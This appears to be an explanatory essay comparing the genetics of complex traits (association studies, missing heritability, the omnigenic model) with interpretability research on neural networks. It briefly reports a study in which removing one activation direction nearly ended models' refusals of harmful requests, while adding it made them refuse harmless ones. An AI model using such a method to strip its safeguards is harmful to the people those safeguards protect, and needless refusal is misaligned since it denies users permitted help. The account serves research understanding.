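With so many genetic signals for type 2 diabetes, it is tempting to conclude that a trait with thousands of causes must be beyond anyone's control. The arithmetic doesn't support this. Suppose 10,000 variants affect a trait. Each has a version that raises the trait and a version that lowers it, the two versions are equally common, and all the effects are the same size and simply add up. At two copies of each variant, a person has 20,000 copies in all, of which 10,000 are the raising version on average. If people inherit the variants independently of one another, the number of raising versions has a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely people differ) of

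√(20,000 × ½ × ½) ≈ 71

Switching 71 copies from the lowering to the raising version therefore moves an average person up by one standard deviation, past about 84% of the population. Switching all 10,000 of that person's lowering copies would move them up by about 141 standard deviations. Almost nobody is naturally more than four standard deviations from the average, because the raising and lowering versions nearly cancel out in any one person. For height, with a standard deviation of 7 centimeters, a shift of 141 standard deviations would add almost 10 meters. No human body could grow that tall, so the effects would have to stop adding up long before then. But a shift of one or two standard deviations would be a large change for most purposes, and it requires switching only a small fraction of the variants.

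Under these assumptions, many small causes make it easier to pass the dose test. Each switch moves the trait by 1/71 of a standard deviation, so an editor could produce a change of almost any size by choosing how many switches to flip. Having many causes can also help the editor avoid side effects. Suppose the same variants affect 100 other traits, again by simple addition. Keeping those traits fixed imposes 100 conditions on 10,000 adjustable quantities. Many combinations would still raise the first trait, unless the variants' effects on it are a weighted sum of their effects on the other 100. Mitchell and Cheney's breeder relies on the same freedom when raising milk yield without changing the size of the cows. The editor would have to know all these effects accurately, which is difficult when they are this small.

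Interactions between causes are a more serious obstacle. Suppose variant A raises a trait by one unit on its own, variant B does the same, and the two together have no effect. Adding A then raises the trait by one unit in people without B and lowers it by one unit in people with B. If half the population has B, the average effect of A is zero, even though adding it would change the trait in everyone. A researcher who tested A without recording B would find no effect, and a gene editor who relied on that average could not predict whether adding A would raise or lower the trait in a given person.

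With 10,000 genetic variants, there are 49,995,000 pairs and about 167 billion groups of three that could interact, too many to measure in people. Most of these interactions may be zero or tiny, and genetic effects on many traits seem to be mostly additive. Neural networks, however, have interactions built in. For example, a neuron that adds two inputs, subtracts 1 and replaces any negative result with zero will output 1 if both inputs are 1, but 0 if one input is 1 and the other is 0. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, says that many behaviors arise from structured interactions among components in several layers, which is why researchers look for circuits as well as individual features.

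### How the choice of units matters

Whether an outcome has many causes or only one can depend on what a researcher counts as a cause. Suppose a layer has 4,096 neurons and the model represents the harmfulness of a request as a direction spread evenly across all of them. If the direction has length 1, each neuron's share is 1/√4,096, or 1/64. When the feature has a strength of 10, it contributes 10/64 to each neuron's activation. To read the strength back, the next layer multiplies each activation by 1/64 and adds up the results:

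4,096 × (10/64) × (1/64) = 10

Removing one neuron lowers this reading by 10/4,096, from 10 to about 9.998. A researcher who removed the neurons one at a time would conclude that harmfulness depends on thousands of tiny causes. But adding a single vector, with 5/64 in every position, raises the reading from 10 to 15. The number of causes therefore depends on whether the researcher counts neurons, which gives 4,096, or directions, which gives one.

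A polygenic score is also a weighted sum, so it is a direction in a space with one axis per variant. The practical difference is that a computer can add a number to each of 4,096 activations in one operation, while no existing tool can change 10,000 chosen places in a living person's DNA at once.

The effect in this example is exact only at the layer where the researcher adds the vector. Later layers needn't respond proportionally, so a 50% rise in the reading may not cause a 50% rise in anything the model does. Superposition also makes side effects likely. If another feature's direction overlaps this one by a tenth, adding 5 to this feature's reading raises the other's by 0.5.

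Real models do contain directions with large effects. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models that normally refused 65 to 91% of 572 harmful requests. Removing a single direction from the activations that pass between layers reduced refusals to at most 1.4% in every model. Adding a direction made the models refuse at least 94.5% of harmless requests. These results favor Hendrycks and Hiscott's view that patterns across many neurons are better units than single neurons. But both changes push refusal nearly to an extreme, and a developer who wants to lower refusals from 20% to 5% needs much finer control.

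### What experiments can establish about a mechanism

The larger aim of He and colleagues was a general theory of how much evidence it takes to establish a claim about how a network works inside, such as "some set of at most three attention heads carries the answer in this task". Attention heads are the components that move information between tokens. Even with complete access, researchers usually have to test such a claim by experiment, because they can't try every prompt.

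The theory starts from the network's true mechanism and looks for the most similar mechanism that would make the claim false. *D** is the amount of information that one well-chosen experiment gives, on average, for telling these two apart. A researcher also picks α, the acceptable risk of asserting a false claim. He and colleagues proved that any procedure that keeps to this risk, and is sure to confirm a true claim eventually, needs on average at least

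log(1/α) / D*

experiments, where log is the natural logarithm. They also found a procedure that approaches this minimum as α gets very small.

For example, a researcher replaces the outputs of some attention heads with outputs from a different prompt and checks whether the model's answer changes to match. The claim is that this works more than 90% of the time, and the true rate is 92%. The nearest false case is a rate of exactly 90%, so

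D* = 0.92 × log(0.92/0.90) + 0.08 × log(0.08/0.10) ≈ 0.0024

With α at 5%, log(1/α) is about 3, and the researcher needs at least about 1,260 experiments. If the true rate is 91%, the minimum rises to about 5,230. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of experiments needed, so a claim that is only just true can take a very large number to confirm.

D* is sometimes zero, and then no number of experiments is enough. He and colleagues built two small networks, one with feedback between units and one in which signals travel only forward. Both respond to inputs in exactly the same way at a chosen delay, so nobody can tell them apart by setting the input and reading the output at that delay. Recording a single unit identifies the network with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. This is a strong argument for complete access, at least when the aim is to know the mechanism. Partial access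 can also fail. When the researchers left one unit unrecorded in another small network, very different mechanisms produced identical data, however long they watched.

Trained networks with the same behavior also had different circuits. He and colleagues trained 30 small networks to say whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones. Every network got every answer right, but the smallest set of units that carried the answer more than 90% of the time had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. They also studied language models that had to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Among five models that differed only in their random training seed, some needed two attention heads and others three to carry the answer more than 95% of the time. A circuit found in one model may therefore be wrong for a nearly identical model, even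 if the two are equally accurate on every test.

The researchers then applied the method to seven larger language models, with up to 7.6 billion weights. They wrote down 223 claims about circuits in advance and predicted a range for how many experiments each would need. They confirmed 220 of the claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 experiments for each. The number of experiments fell within the predicted range for 89% of the claims. More common methods are less reliable. When researchers test many candidate circuits on the same 100 prompts and report any that clear the threshold, some will clear it by luck. In He and colleagues' tests, this approach accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time, and 16% of the time even with 2,000 prompts.

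The 220 confirmed claims are good evidence that researchers can establish facts about mechanisms in real models, but weaker evidence that they can forecast a model's behavior. The tasks were narrow, such as naming a country's capital, and each confirmation covers only the kind of prompts the researchers sampled. The researchers predicted the resources their own experiments would need, not how a model would behave in unfamiliar conditions.

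### Several explanations for one behavior

Even a confirmed explanation may not be the only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found that different circuits inside one network could each reproduce its behavior, and that a single circuit could have more than one interpretation. When they started from an algorithm and looked for a part of the network that behaves like it, they found that several algorithms matched the same network and that a single algorithm matched different parts of it.

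How much the choice between explanations matters depends on what they are for. A small logical function has only a handful of possible inputs, so any explanation that gets all the outputs right is enough for forecasting. The choice matters more for editing the network, because each explanation identifies different parts. With a large model, it matters for forecasting too. Suppose one explanation is that a model refuses requests that mention weapons, and another is that it refuses requests that would help someone cause harm. If every test prompt does both or neither, both explanations pass, but they give opposite forecasts for a question about the history of swords. Someone would have to think of that question and test it to find out which forecast is right.

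Finding explanations can also take a lot of computation. A network with 14 candidate heads has 16,384 possible sets of heads, which He and colleagues could test exhaustively. Each extra head doubles the number, and their larger models had up to 10^26 sets of the sizes they considered. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham of the computational complexity of this search. Complexity results often concern the worst case, however, and trained networks may be easier to search.

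Work by He and colleagues suggests that the difficulty depends heavily on the claim. To confirm that some small set of heads is enough, they needed only one good example, and an ordinary search found one without going through all 10^26 sets. To confirm that no smaller set would do, they had to rule out every smaller set. For pairs of heads, that took 100,000 to 300,000 experiments per model. A model with 576 heads has 165,600 pairs but about 32 million groups of three, so the number of experiments soon becomes impractical. Safety claims often have this second form. For example, confirming that a model has no mechanism for deceiving its users requires ruling out every possible mechanism of that kind.

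### Calculating instead of sampling

ARC hopes to make claims about all of a model's inputs without testing each one. Its researchers want to calculate a network's average behavior directly from its weights, at least as accurately as random testing would with the same amount of computation. They conjecture that this is always possible given a suitable explanation of the network, and they call this conjecture the matching sampling principle.

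A single neuron's average output can be calculated from its weights and the distribution of its inputs, without running it. Suppose the neuron has weights 0.6 and 0.8, its two inputs are independent random numbers from a standard bell curve, and it replaces negative sums with zero. The weighted sum also follows a standard bell curve, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, so the average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating that average by running the neuron on random inputs would take about 3,400 of them for a typical error of 0.01.

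The benefit is greatest for rare events. *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Random testing would need around 10^18 trials to produce it once. Someone who knew the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, with about three million trials in all, and multiply the results.

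In May 2026, ARC's researchers showed that they could estimate the average output of simple layered networks with random weights more efficiently than by sampling (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*). Their method starts with the statistics of the inputs and calculates the averages and correlations of each layer's activations from those of the layer before. For more accuracy, it also tracks statistics that describe how far the activations depart from a bell curve. They proved that for networks of a fixed depth, and when the required error is small, the method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the number of neurons in a layer. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

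Wu and colleagues' method did even better on rare outputs. A researcher with enough computation for a million random tests, for example, would probably never see an output with a probability of one in 100 million. The method sometimes estimated probabilities to within 30% even when they were that far below what sampling could detect.

This shows that running a network is not always the most efficient way to predict its behavior. But the result covers only averages over random inputs in untrained networks. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that the method relies on activations staying close to a bell curve, and that training can make particular departures from that curve much more important. Those departures come from what the network has learned, so they are probably what a developer most wants to know about. The method also scales worse with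 depth than sampling, and it often takes longer in practice because nobody has optimized it for real hardware.

Researchers have made some progress with trained networks. In an October 2025 talk, *Low probability estimation*, an ARC researcher reported that methods using the internals of small language models beat simple random sampling at estimating the chance of rare outputs. But ARC would still consider it a major breakthrough for such methods to match sampling at estimating the accuracy of its 432-weight network.

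Predicting the behavior of large models this way is much further off. In *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post, the group's executive director writes that he can measure how often GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, solves a certain kind of math problem, but cannot predict the rate by analyzing how the model works. He thinks every such regularity very likely has an explanation, but sees a less than even chance that finding it is about as easy as training the network was. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI can do the work better than its researchers.

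## Association studies: how many variants shape a trait

To study a trait such as height, geneticists compare many people and look for variants that are more common in tall people than in short ones. They use this method, the genome-wide association study (GWAS), because nobody can yet calculate a person's height from their DNA by working through the biology. GWAS produced the 1,289 diabetes signals and the entries in the GWAS Catalog. Its results are the closest thing genetics has to a complete map from DNA to traits.

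### How an association study works

Researchers first measure the trait in as many people as they can recruit. A chip reads each person's DNA at hundreds of thousands of places where people commonly differ, and software infers others by comparison with fully sequenced genomes. For each variant, the researchers then fit a straight line relating the trait to the number of copies of one version a person carries, after adjusting for age, sex and ancestry. If people with no copies average 170.0 centimeters tall, people with one copy 170.1 and people with two 170.2, the estimated effect is 1 millimeter per copy.

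Some variants will seem to matter by luck. Among a million variants with no effect at all, about 50,000 would pass the usual 5% test of significance. So researchers divide 5% by a million, and count only results that chance would produce less than once in 20 million tries. To pass, an effect has to be about 5.5 times its standard error, which is why these studies need so many people. Suppose the two versions of a variant are equally common and each copy of one adds 0.01 standard deviations of height, or 0.7 millimeters. The variant's share of the variation in height is

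2 × ½ × ½ × 0.01² = 0.00005

or 0.005%. An even chance of detecting it takes about 30/0.00005, or 600,000 people (30 is roughly 5.5 squared). An effect a fifth as large takes 25 times as many, or 15 million.

A flagged variant may not affect the trait itself. Parents pass on DNA in long stretches, so neighboring variants are usually inherited together, and any of them could be the cause. According to *Towards identification of molecular mechanisms of short stature*, researchers have only rarely shown that the flagged variant is the cause. Even when they know which variant is responsible, they may not know which gene it acts on, because the variant may lie in an enhancer far from the gene it regulates.

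Differences in ancestry can also produce misleading associations. If a study of height mixes Dutch and Italian participants, any variant that is more common in the Netherlands will look like it increases height, because Dutch people are taller on average. Researchers correct for this using overall patterns in the DNA, but the correction can be incomplete.

### The map for height

Height is easy to measure and strongly heritable, so geneticists have studied it more thoroughly than any other polygenic trait. Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues (2022), in *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height*, combined data from 281 studies, covering about 5.4 million participants, and found 12,111 separate signals. The count had grown steadily with sample size. Their reanalysis of older data found 240 signals in 130,000 people and 2,794 in about 700,000.

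The signals fall into 7,209 segments of DNA that average 90,000 letters and together cover about 21% of the genome. These segments account for essentially all of the heritability from common variants in people of European ancestry, and more than 90% of it in other groups. When the researchers drew segments around randomly chosen variants with similar properties, those segments accounted for only about 27%. More participants would therefore add little to the map of common variants, at least for people of European ancestry. Yengo and colleagues estimate that other traits might need far larger studies to reach the same point, perhaps 35 million people for schizophrenia and 50 million for body mass index.

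The 12,111 variants explain about 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry, but only 10 to 20% in other populations. One reason is that about three-quarters of the participants had mostly European ancestry. The biology seems to be broadly the same everywhere, since the estimated effects in different groups were moderately to highly correlated. But populations differ in how common each variant is and which nearby variants are inherited with it. A variant that reliably accompanies the causal one in Europeans may not do so in West Africans. Yengo and colleagues estimate that such differences explain up to 84% of the drop in accuracy between European and African ancestries. Markers can therefore predict a trait well in the population where they were identified and poorly elsewhere, even when the underlying causes are the same.

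The map is biologically plausible. Its signals cluster near genes that cause disorders of skeletal growth when damaged, including 25 near one such gene, *ACAN*. But the same broad groups of genes had already stood out with about 250,000 participants. The next 5 million mostly helped to locate the variants, and the researchers still call identifying which genes those variants act on "a key bottleneck".

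### Missing heritability

Early association studies disappointed geneticists. The first three for height had over 50,000 participants between them and found 54 places in the genome that together explained about 5% of the variation, according to *Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data*. Family studies had estimated the heritability of height at around 80%. Geneticists called the gap *missing heritability* and proposed many explanations, including rare variants that the chips didn't measure, interactions between genes, and overestimates of heritability in the family studies.

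Much of it turned out to be in common variants whose effects were too small to pass the strict test. Researchers can estimate what all the variants contribute together without identifying any of them. They measure how similar the DNA is between pairs of unrelated people, then check whether pairs with slightly more similar DNA also have more similar heights.

Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, did this with whole genomes instead of chips. They used 347,630 people of European ancestry from UK Biobank, a health study of about half a million British volunteers, and included about 40 million variants, some as rare as one copy in 10,000. Across 34 traits, these variants accounted for an average of 88% of the heritability estimated from relatives in the same study. Common variants contributed 68 percentage points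 and rare ones 20. For 15 traits, the estimates from genomes and from relatives didn't differ significantly.

For some traits, heritability estimates from sequences are still lower than those from relatives. The estimates were 71% and 88% for height, and 13% and 38% for the length of telomeres, the caps on the ends of chromosomes. Even rarer variants, large rearrangements of DNA and stretches missing from the reference genome may explain some of the difference. Interactions between genes may also have inflated the estimates from relatives. The 88% average across traits might be too high, because the researchers chose traits for which rare variants had a detectable effect. They also didn't use twin studies as a baseline, and these often give higher heritabilities.

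*The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won*, a commentary on the study, reports that both sides of the debate think the study settles the matter but disagree about the answer. For predictive control, the absolute numbers matter more than the 88%. Heritability estimated from sequences averaged only 28%, and *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* notes that two other methods, applied to other data, also give about 30%. Even a polygenic score with every effect exactly right would therefore leave about 70% of the variation in a typical trait unexplained.

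Researchers can also know that the heritability is somewhere in the genome without knowing where. Wainschtein and colleagues ran association studies on all 34 traits and found 12,129 signals. On average, these signals explained 31% of the heritability from common variants and 11% of the heritability from rare variants.

### From Fisher to the omnigenic model

In the early 1900s, geneticists disagreed about whether genes could explain traits like height. Gregor Mendel's peas came in distinct types, such as round and wrinkled, but people's heights vary smoothly. In 1918 the statistician R. A. Fisher showed that many separate genes can add up to a smooth bell curve. With one variant, a person can have 0, 1 or 2 copies of the version that makes people taller. With ten equally important variants, the total can be anything from 0 to 20. If both versions of each variant are equally common, about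 18% of people have exactly ten taller copies, and about one in a million has all 20. As the number of genes grows and each effect shrinks, the distribution gets closer to a smooth curve. Geneticists call the limiting case the *infinitesimal model*.

Fisher's model worked well for plant and animal breeding, but it didn't show how many genes were involved, because even a trait shaped by fewer than ten genes can follow something close to a bell curve. In 1999 researchers concluded that autism must involve a large number of places in the genome, "perhaps ≥15", which seemed high at the time.

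Boyle, Li and Pritchard (2017), in *An Expanded View of Complex Traits*, estimated that more than 100,000 variants affect height, and that most 100,000-letter stretches of the genome contain at least one. They also cited an estimate by Alkes Price and colleagues that between 71% and 100% of one-megabase (million-letter) windows contribute to the heritability of schizophrenia. The genome has about 3,000 such windows, with an average of six or seven genes in each, so a window can contribute even if most of its genes do not.

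The later height map is more concentrated than Boyle and colleagues expected. If 21% of the genome holds nearly all the heritability from common variants, the other 79% can't contribute much. But the two findings are compatible at the scale of one-megabase windows, since 7,209 segments could easily overlap most of the 3,000 windows.

Boyle and colleagues proposed the *omnigenic model* to explain why so many variants matter. In this model, a modest number of *core genes* affect a disease directly. All the other genes active in the relevant tissue are *peripheral genes*, which affect the disease only by influencing core genes. The genes and proteins in a cell form a dense network, so any gene is probably only a few steps from a core gene. A variant might slightly change the activity of one gene, whose protein affects a second gene, which affects a core gene.

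Each peripheral gene has a weak effect, but there may be 100 or more of them for every core gene. Suppose there are 100 core genes and 10,000 peripheral ones, and a variant near a peripheral gene has a fifth of the effect of one near a core gene. A variant's contribution to heritability depends on the square of its effect, so the core genes would contribute 100 × 1 = 100 units and the peripheral genes 10,000 × 0.04 = 400 units, or 80% of the total.

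The evidence for schizophrenia fits this description. Variants near genes active only outside the brain contributed little or nothing. But genes active throughout the body contributed more in total than brain-specific genes, because there are more of them. Rare variants with large effects, by contrast, clustered in genes for the connections between neurons, which could be core genes.

Work on yeast also supports the idea of a dense network. *Genetics of trans-regulatory variation in gene expression* reports 36,498 links between places in the genome and the activity of particular genes in a cross between two strains. Of the 5,720 genes measured, only 77 had no link, and the others typically had six.

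If the model is right, side effects will be common. Boyle and colleagues expect nearly any variant that affects gene activity in a tissue to have weak effects on every disease that involves that tissue, which they call *network pleiotropy*. Wainschtein and colleagues found that about 8% of the variants they detected were associated with at least two of their 34 traits, and one was associated with 14. The real share is probably much higher, because a variant with a strong effect on one trait and weak effects on ten others would usually pass the strict test only for the first.

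### Objections to core genes

The geneticist Naomi Wray and her colleagues replied in 2018 that the existence of core genes is an unwarranted assumption. Quanta Magazine's *Theory Suggests That All Genes Affect Every Complex Trait* reports that Wray thinks most common diseases may come from disturbances at countless places in the genome, together with the environment, and don't have to act through a small set of special genes. She would rather use the data on each trait to settle the question. The geneticist David Goldstein also doubted that disease must act through core genes, but he agreed with the paper's warning that a gene near a weak signal may be a poor drug target.

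Boyle and colleagues had raised some of these doubts themselves. They offered several possible definitions of a core gene and accepted that some diseases might not have any. This makes the model hard to refute, since a researcher who finds no core genes for a disease can call that disease an exception. The disagreement matters for control because core genes would give drug developers a few strong targets. Without them, developers may have to choose among thousands of weak ones.

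Three traits with well-understood biology provide a better test. *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways* (Sinnott-Armstrong, Naqvi and colleagues, 2021) studied blood levels of urate (a waste product that can cause gout), the growth-related hormone IGF-1, and testosterone in about 300,000 UK Biobank participants. Biologists already knew many of the genes involved in making, carrying or removing these substances, so the researchers could list likely core genes in advance.

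Eight of the ten genes known to be involved in moving urate through the kidneys lay near a signal, as did 10 of the 14 in the pathway by which the liver releases IGF-1. Yet the core pathways mostly accounted for only about 1 to 11% of the heritability from common variants, though a single urate gene accounted for about 20%. The rest came from variants spread almost evenly across the genome, and the researchers conservatively estimated that each trait had around 10,000 causal variants.

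Core genes seem to exist for some traits, and they explain little of the variation, as Boyle and colleagues predicted. But Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues didn't have the data to test whether the background variants work by influencing core genes. Wray's view that many of these variants act in other ways is still possible, especially for a disease like schizophrenia, where nobody can list the core genes in advance.

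The testosterone results also show that a variant's effect can depend heavily on the rest of the body. The variants that affect testosterone in men are almost entirely different from those that affect it in women, and the genetic correlation between the sexes is about zero. In men, the brain adjusts testosterone production in response to the hormone's level in the blood. This feedback is much weaker in women, who make about half of their testosterone in the adrenal glands, which the feedback does not control. Predictions based only on each variant's average effect across the sexes would therefore be wrong for both.

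### How far the effects add up

A polygenic score treats genetic effects as additive. If genes often interacted in ways that changed a trait, a neural network should be able to learn those interactions and predict the trait better. Kelemen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of deep-learning-based approaches to improve polygenic scores*, tested this on 28 traits in UK Biobank. They trained each network on DNA from up to 75,000 people and compared it with an existing additive score. The median network explained 93.2% as much variation as the additive score did.

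The researchers also trained versions of the networks that could only add up the effects of individual variants. The full networks did better than these by a median of 6.9%, which might suggest that interactions between variants play a small part, though some of the advantage may not come from real interactions. When the causal variant isn't measured, a combination of two neighboring variants can indicate its presence better than either one alone, which looks like an interaction between the neighbors. The researchers reduced this problem by building the additive score's weights into the networks' inputs. Also, 21 of the 28 traits were cancers, which may not be typical.

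Verplaetse, Passemiers and colleagues (2023), in *Large sample size and nonlinear sparse models outline epistatic effects*, found that a neural network with few connections distinguished people with inflammatory bowel disease from people without it better than additive models did. However, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues looked for interactions among the 77 strongest IGF-1 signals, many of them in the same pathway, and found none.

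Additive scores can work well even when the biology isn't additive. Suppose a trait appears only in people who have both variant A and variant B, and 90% of people have each, independently of the other. Neither variant does anything alone, but nearly everyone has B, so for most people the trait depends on whether they have A. A score that adds an effect for A to an effect for B therefore explains about 95% of the variation. If only half the population had each variant, it would explain two-thirds. Kelemen and colleagues saw something similar when they simulated traits built entirely from interactions among groups of four variants. The full networks beat networks that could only add effects by only about 10%. Predicting a trait well across a population is therefore weak evidence about what an edit would do in one person.

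### Yeast under controlled conditions

Geneticists can avoid many of the complications of human studies by working with yeast. In 2013 Joshua Bloom and colleagues crossed two strains and measured how the offspring grew. Each offspring gets a random half of its variants from each parent, so every variant is present in about half of the offspring and none is rare. Researchers can also grow all the offspring in the same conditions. Shen (2013), in *The curse of the missing heritability*, notes that the locations in the genome that the team linked to growth explained nearly all of the additive genetic contribution.

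A larger cross with 4,390 offspring confirmed this. *Genetic interactions contribute less than additive effects to quantitative trait variation* reports a median of about 42 places per trait, which on average captured 92% of the additive heritability. Across 20 traits, additive effects explained 43.7% of the variation and interactions between pairs explained 9.2%. Interactions thus made up about a sixth of the measurable genetic variation, even though they should be fairly easy to see in this cross because no version is rare. Almost half of the variation had other sources, which would include measurement error and chance differences between colonies.

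These results suggest that missing heritability in humans was largely a problem of small samples and rare variants, not a sign that heredity is too complex to map. But an accurate map doesn't identify the causes. Shen points out that crosses gain statistical power because offspring inherit DNA in large blocks, but that these blocks also make it harder to tell which variant inside them matters. *Rare variants contribute disproportionately to quantitative trait variation in yeast* (Bloom, Boocock and colleagues, 2019) extended the work to crosses among 16 strains. It found over 4,500 places that affect growth, but could narrow only about 8% of them to a single gene.

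### Adding experiments to associations

Researchers can link a place in the genome to a mechanism by combining association data with experiments that silence genes. *Causal modeling of gene effects from regulators to programs to traits* (2025) does this for three related blood traits, using burden tests and Perturb-seq. Burden tests pool rare variants that disable the same gene to measure whether carriers differ in the trait. In Perturb-seq, researchers silence different genes in different cells and measure how the activity of other genes changes.

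Suppose people with a disabled copy of gene X have unusually large red blood cells, and silencing X in the laboratory reduces the activity of a set of genes for cell division. If silencing other genes has the same effect on that set, and people with disabled copies of those genes also have large red blood cells, then X probably acts through cell division. The researchers combined many such comparisons into a diagram of which genes control which groups of genes, and how those groups affect the three traits.

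This begins to fill in the network that the omnigenic model only assumed, and it gives the direction of each effect. But it's a proof of concept, and it relies on disabling or silencing genes, which is a much larger change than most common variants make. Someone who knows that losing a gene enlarges red blood cells still doesn't know how much a 5% drop in its activity would enlarge them.

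## Maps of model components: how many units shape a behavior

An association study lists genetic variants and estimates how much each one matters. Interpretability researchers want a similar list of a model's parts. They also want to know what each part does and how the parts affect one another, which the genetic lists mostly leave out.

Such a map would show whether people can briefly describe what activates each part and what it does, and whether a behavior depends on a few parts or thousands. A system's parts can be easy to describe even when one outcome depends on thousands of them. For example, biologists know very well what the insulin gene does, but type 2 diabetes has 1,289 genetic signals.

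### Why researchers gave up on neurons

Neurons are the obvious parts to start with, but researchers were discouraged early on to find that some respond to several unrelated things. They call these neurons *polysemantic*. One neuron in an image-recognition network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Another, in a small language model, responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

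Two measurements in 2023 suggested that most neurons were hard to interpret. Anthropic's researchers scored neurons in a one-layer language model for interpretability, and the median neuron got 0 out of 14, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, cites both figures in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* and now thinks the field drew the wrong conclusion from them.

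The usual conclusion was superposition. One influential piece of evidence was a circuit that Cammarata and Olah found in an image network in 2019, in which a feature for cars seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs in the next layer. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature among the dog neurons, where later layers could recover it.

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, a later paper, also gives evidence against using single neurons as the unit of description. In AlexNet, an image network from 2012, patterns of neurons that vary together described the activations more completely and more understandably than single neurons did.

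### How a sparse autoencoder works and fails

If neurons are mixtures, researchers need some way to separate the ingredients, and the most popular has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE takes the list of activations at one place in a model and calculates a reading for each of its own features. To do this, it multiplies the activations by a table of weights, adds a constant to each result and replaces anything negative with zero. It then multiplies each feature's direction by its reading and adds up the results, which gives an approximate copy of the original activations. Training adjusts the SAE's numbers to reduce

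loss = (size of the copying error)² + λ × (sum of the readings)

The first term favors accurate copies, the second favors using few features at a time, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label, such as "Texas".

The penalty on readings can produce features that the model doesn't have. In the earlier toy network, two neurons represent three features as arrows 120 degrees apart. When A and B are both fully active, the activations form a point halfway between their arrows, one unit from the center. An SAE that describes this point as A plus B has two readings of 1, so its penalty is 2λ. If it has an extra feature that points halfway between A and B, it can copy the point just as well with a single reading of 1, and its penalty is λ. So if A and B often occur together, training may create a feature for the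 combination.

Reducing the penalty in a similar way can make a feature miss cases it should cover. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "snake" as two directions at right angles. If the SAE has a separate feature for each direction, both are active on the word "snake", for a total penalty of 2λ. If its snake feature instead points halfway between the two directions, that feature alone can represent both for a penalty of about 1.4λ, and the S feature stays off. A researcher would then find a feature for words starting with S that skips "snake" for no apparent reason. Researchers call this absorption. In a related problem, splitting, a larger SAE divides one feature into several narrower ones, and it may be unclear which version is closer to what the model uses.

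*Understanding AI from the Inside* lists further failures, including features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that change when researchers retrain the SAE from a different random start. The last of these is a serious problem for a map, because two SAEs trained on the same model can divide it into different features, whereas two laboratories that sequence the same genome find the insulin gene in the same place.

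SAEs also miss some information, which researchers can measure by replacing a model's original activations with the SAE's copy. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that doing this at one layer, with the best SAEs of the time, usually made the model no better at predicting text than one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. Later SAEs may do better, but a circuit usually needs SAEs at several layers, which adds to the error.

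Sensible labels are weaker evidence than they appear. In 2009, neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that SAEs and several other methods can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so researchers need to check that their method finds much more in a trained network than in a random one.

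### Tracing an answer through Claude

A list of features doesn't show how a model gets from a question to an answer. Anthropic's researchers developed *attribution graphs* to show this. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and Lindsey and colleagues used it to study Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The researchers first train a relative of the SAE called a cross-layer transcoder. Its features take the activations entering one layer as input and reproduce the outputs of the neurons in that layer and later ones. The researchers can therefore replace the neurons with these features to create a *replacement model*.

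They then adjust the replacement model to fit one prompt. They add "error nodes" to supply whatever the features missed, and hold fixed which tokens the model takes information from. The output now matches the original model's exactly, and each feature's effect on another is its activation multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. For example, if a Dallas feature has an activation of 4 and its connection to a Texas feature has a weight of 0.5, it adds 2 to the Texas feature's input.

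Even a short prompt can have millions of these connections, so a program removes the least important parts. By default it cuts the number of nodes (mostly features) by about a factor of ten, and the remaining graph explains about 20% less of the behavior. The graph may still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Researchers manually group features with similar meanings to get a diagram they can follow.

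For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the diagram has a direct path from Dallas to Austin as well as the one through Texas. Lindsey and colleagues tested the path through Texas by changing activations in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for "capital", it gave answers that weren't capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a question about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". These results are good evidence that Haiku identifies the state as a step toward the answer.

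Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the method for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, and say that even those capture only a small part of what the model was doing. Ameisen and colleagues also tested a replacement model, without any corrections, for a smaller 18-layer language model. The replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts, in a test that left out the easiest ones.

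Some of the gaps come from holding the model's attention fixed. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as choices. The graph showed that Haiku answered B because of a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but not how it had recognized 1945 as correct. When someone used scrambled spelling to ask for malware, Haiku refused, but nearly every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace why. The graphs also leave out inactive features. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are on by default, and a familiar name turns them off. If Haiku invents an answer because those features were off, the graph won't include them.

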